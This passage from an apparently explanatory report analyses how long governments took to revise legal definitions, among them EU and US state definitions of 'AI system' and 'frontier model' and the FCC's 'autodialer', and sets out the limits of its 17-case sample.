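| "AI system" (EU) | 2024 | European Commission | Guidelines, 2025 | Narrower | 1 |
| Systemic-risk threshold (EU) | 2024 | Nobody | | | 2 so far |
| "Frontier model" (California) | 2025 | Nobody | | | 1 so far |
| "Frontier model" (New York) | 2025 | Legislature | Amendment, 2026 | Wider on cost, narrower on distillation | Under 1 |

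Agencies and other regulators made eight of the 13 first changes, legislatures made three and courts made two. The courts took 19 and 21 years, partly because a judge has to wait for someone to bring a case. Florida's legislature changed a definition already in force after a wave of lawsuits, while Colorado's and New York's rewrote theirs before the laws took effect.

Six of the eight texts written since 2021 changed within two years, but this sample isn't enough to show that governments now revise definitions faster. Only quick revisions of such recent texts could have happened so far. Among the nine texts that are at least ten years old, three changed within two years, and regulators made all three changes.

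The terms are also not a random selection. People write about definitions that caused lawsuits or embarrassed a regulator, and hundreds of others may have worked for decades without attracting attention. Seventeen cases chosen this way can show that something is possible, such as an agency revising a number within a year, but they can't show how often definitions fail or prove that one kind of wording lasts longer than another, especially as the texts differ in age, country and subject.

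The last column measures how long officials took to act, which can differ from how long the definition stayed accurate. Telemarketers had largely abandoned number generators before the FCC acted in 2003, while the European Commission's 2016 regulation on algorithmic trading filled in details before the directive applied. The column also doesn't show whether a change lasted, and the FCC's reading of "autodialer" did not. Of the agency changes in the table, only the FCC's two relied on a federal agency's interpretation of a statute, which *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin* make harder to defend. The Commerce Department was amending its own regulations.
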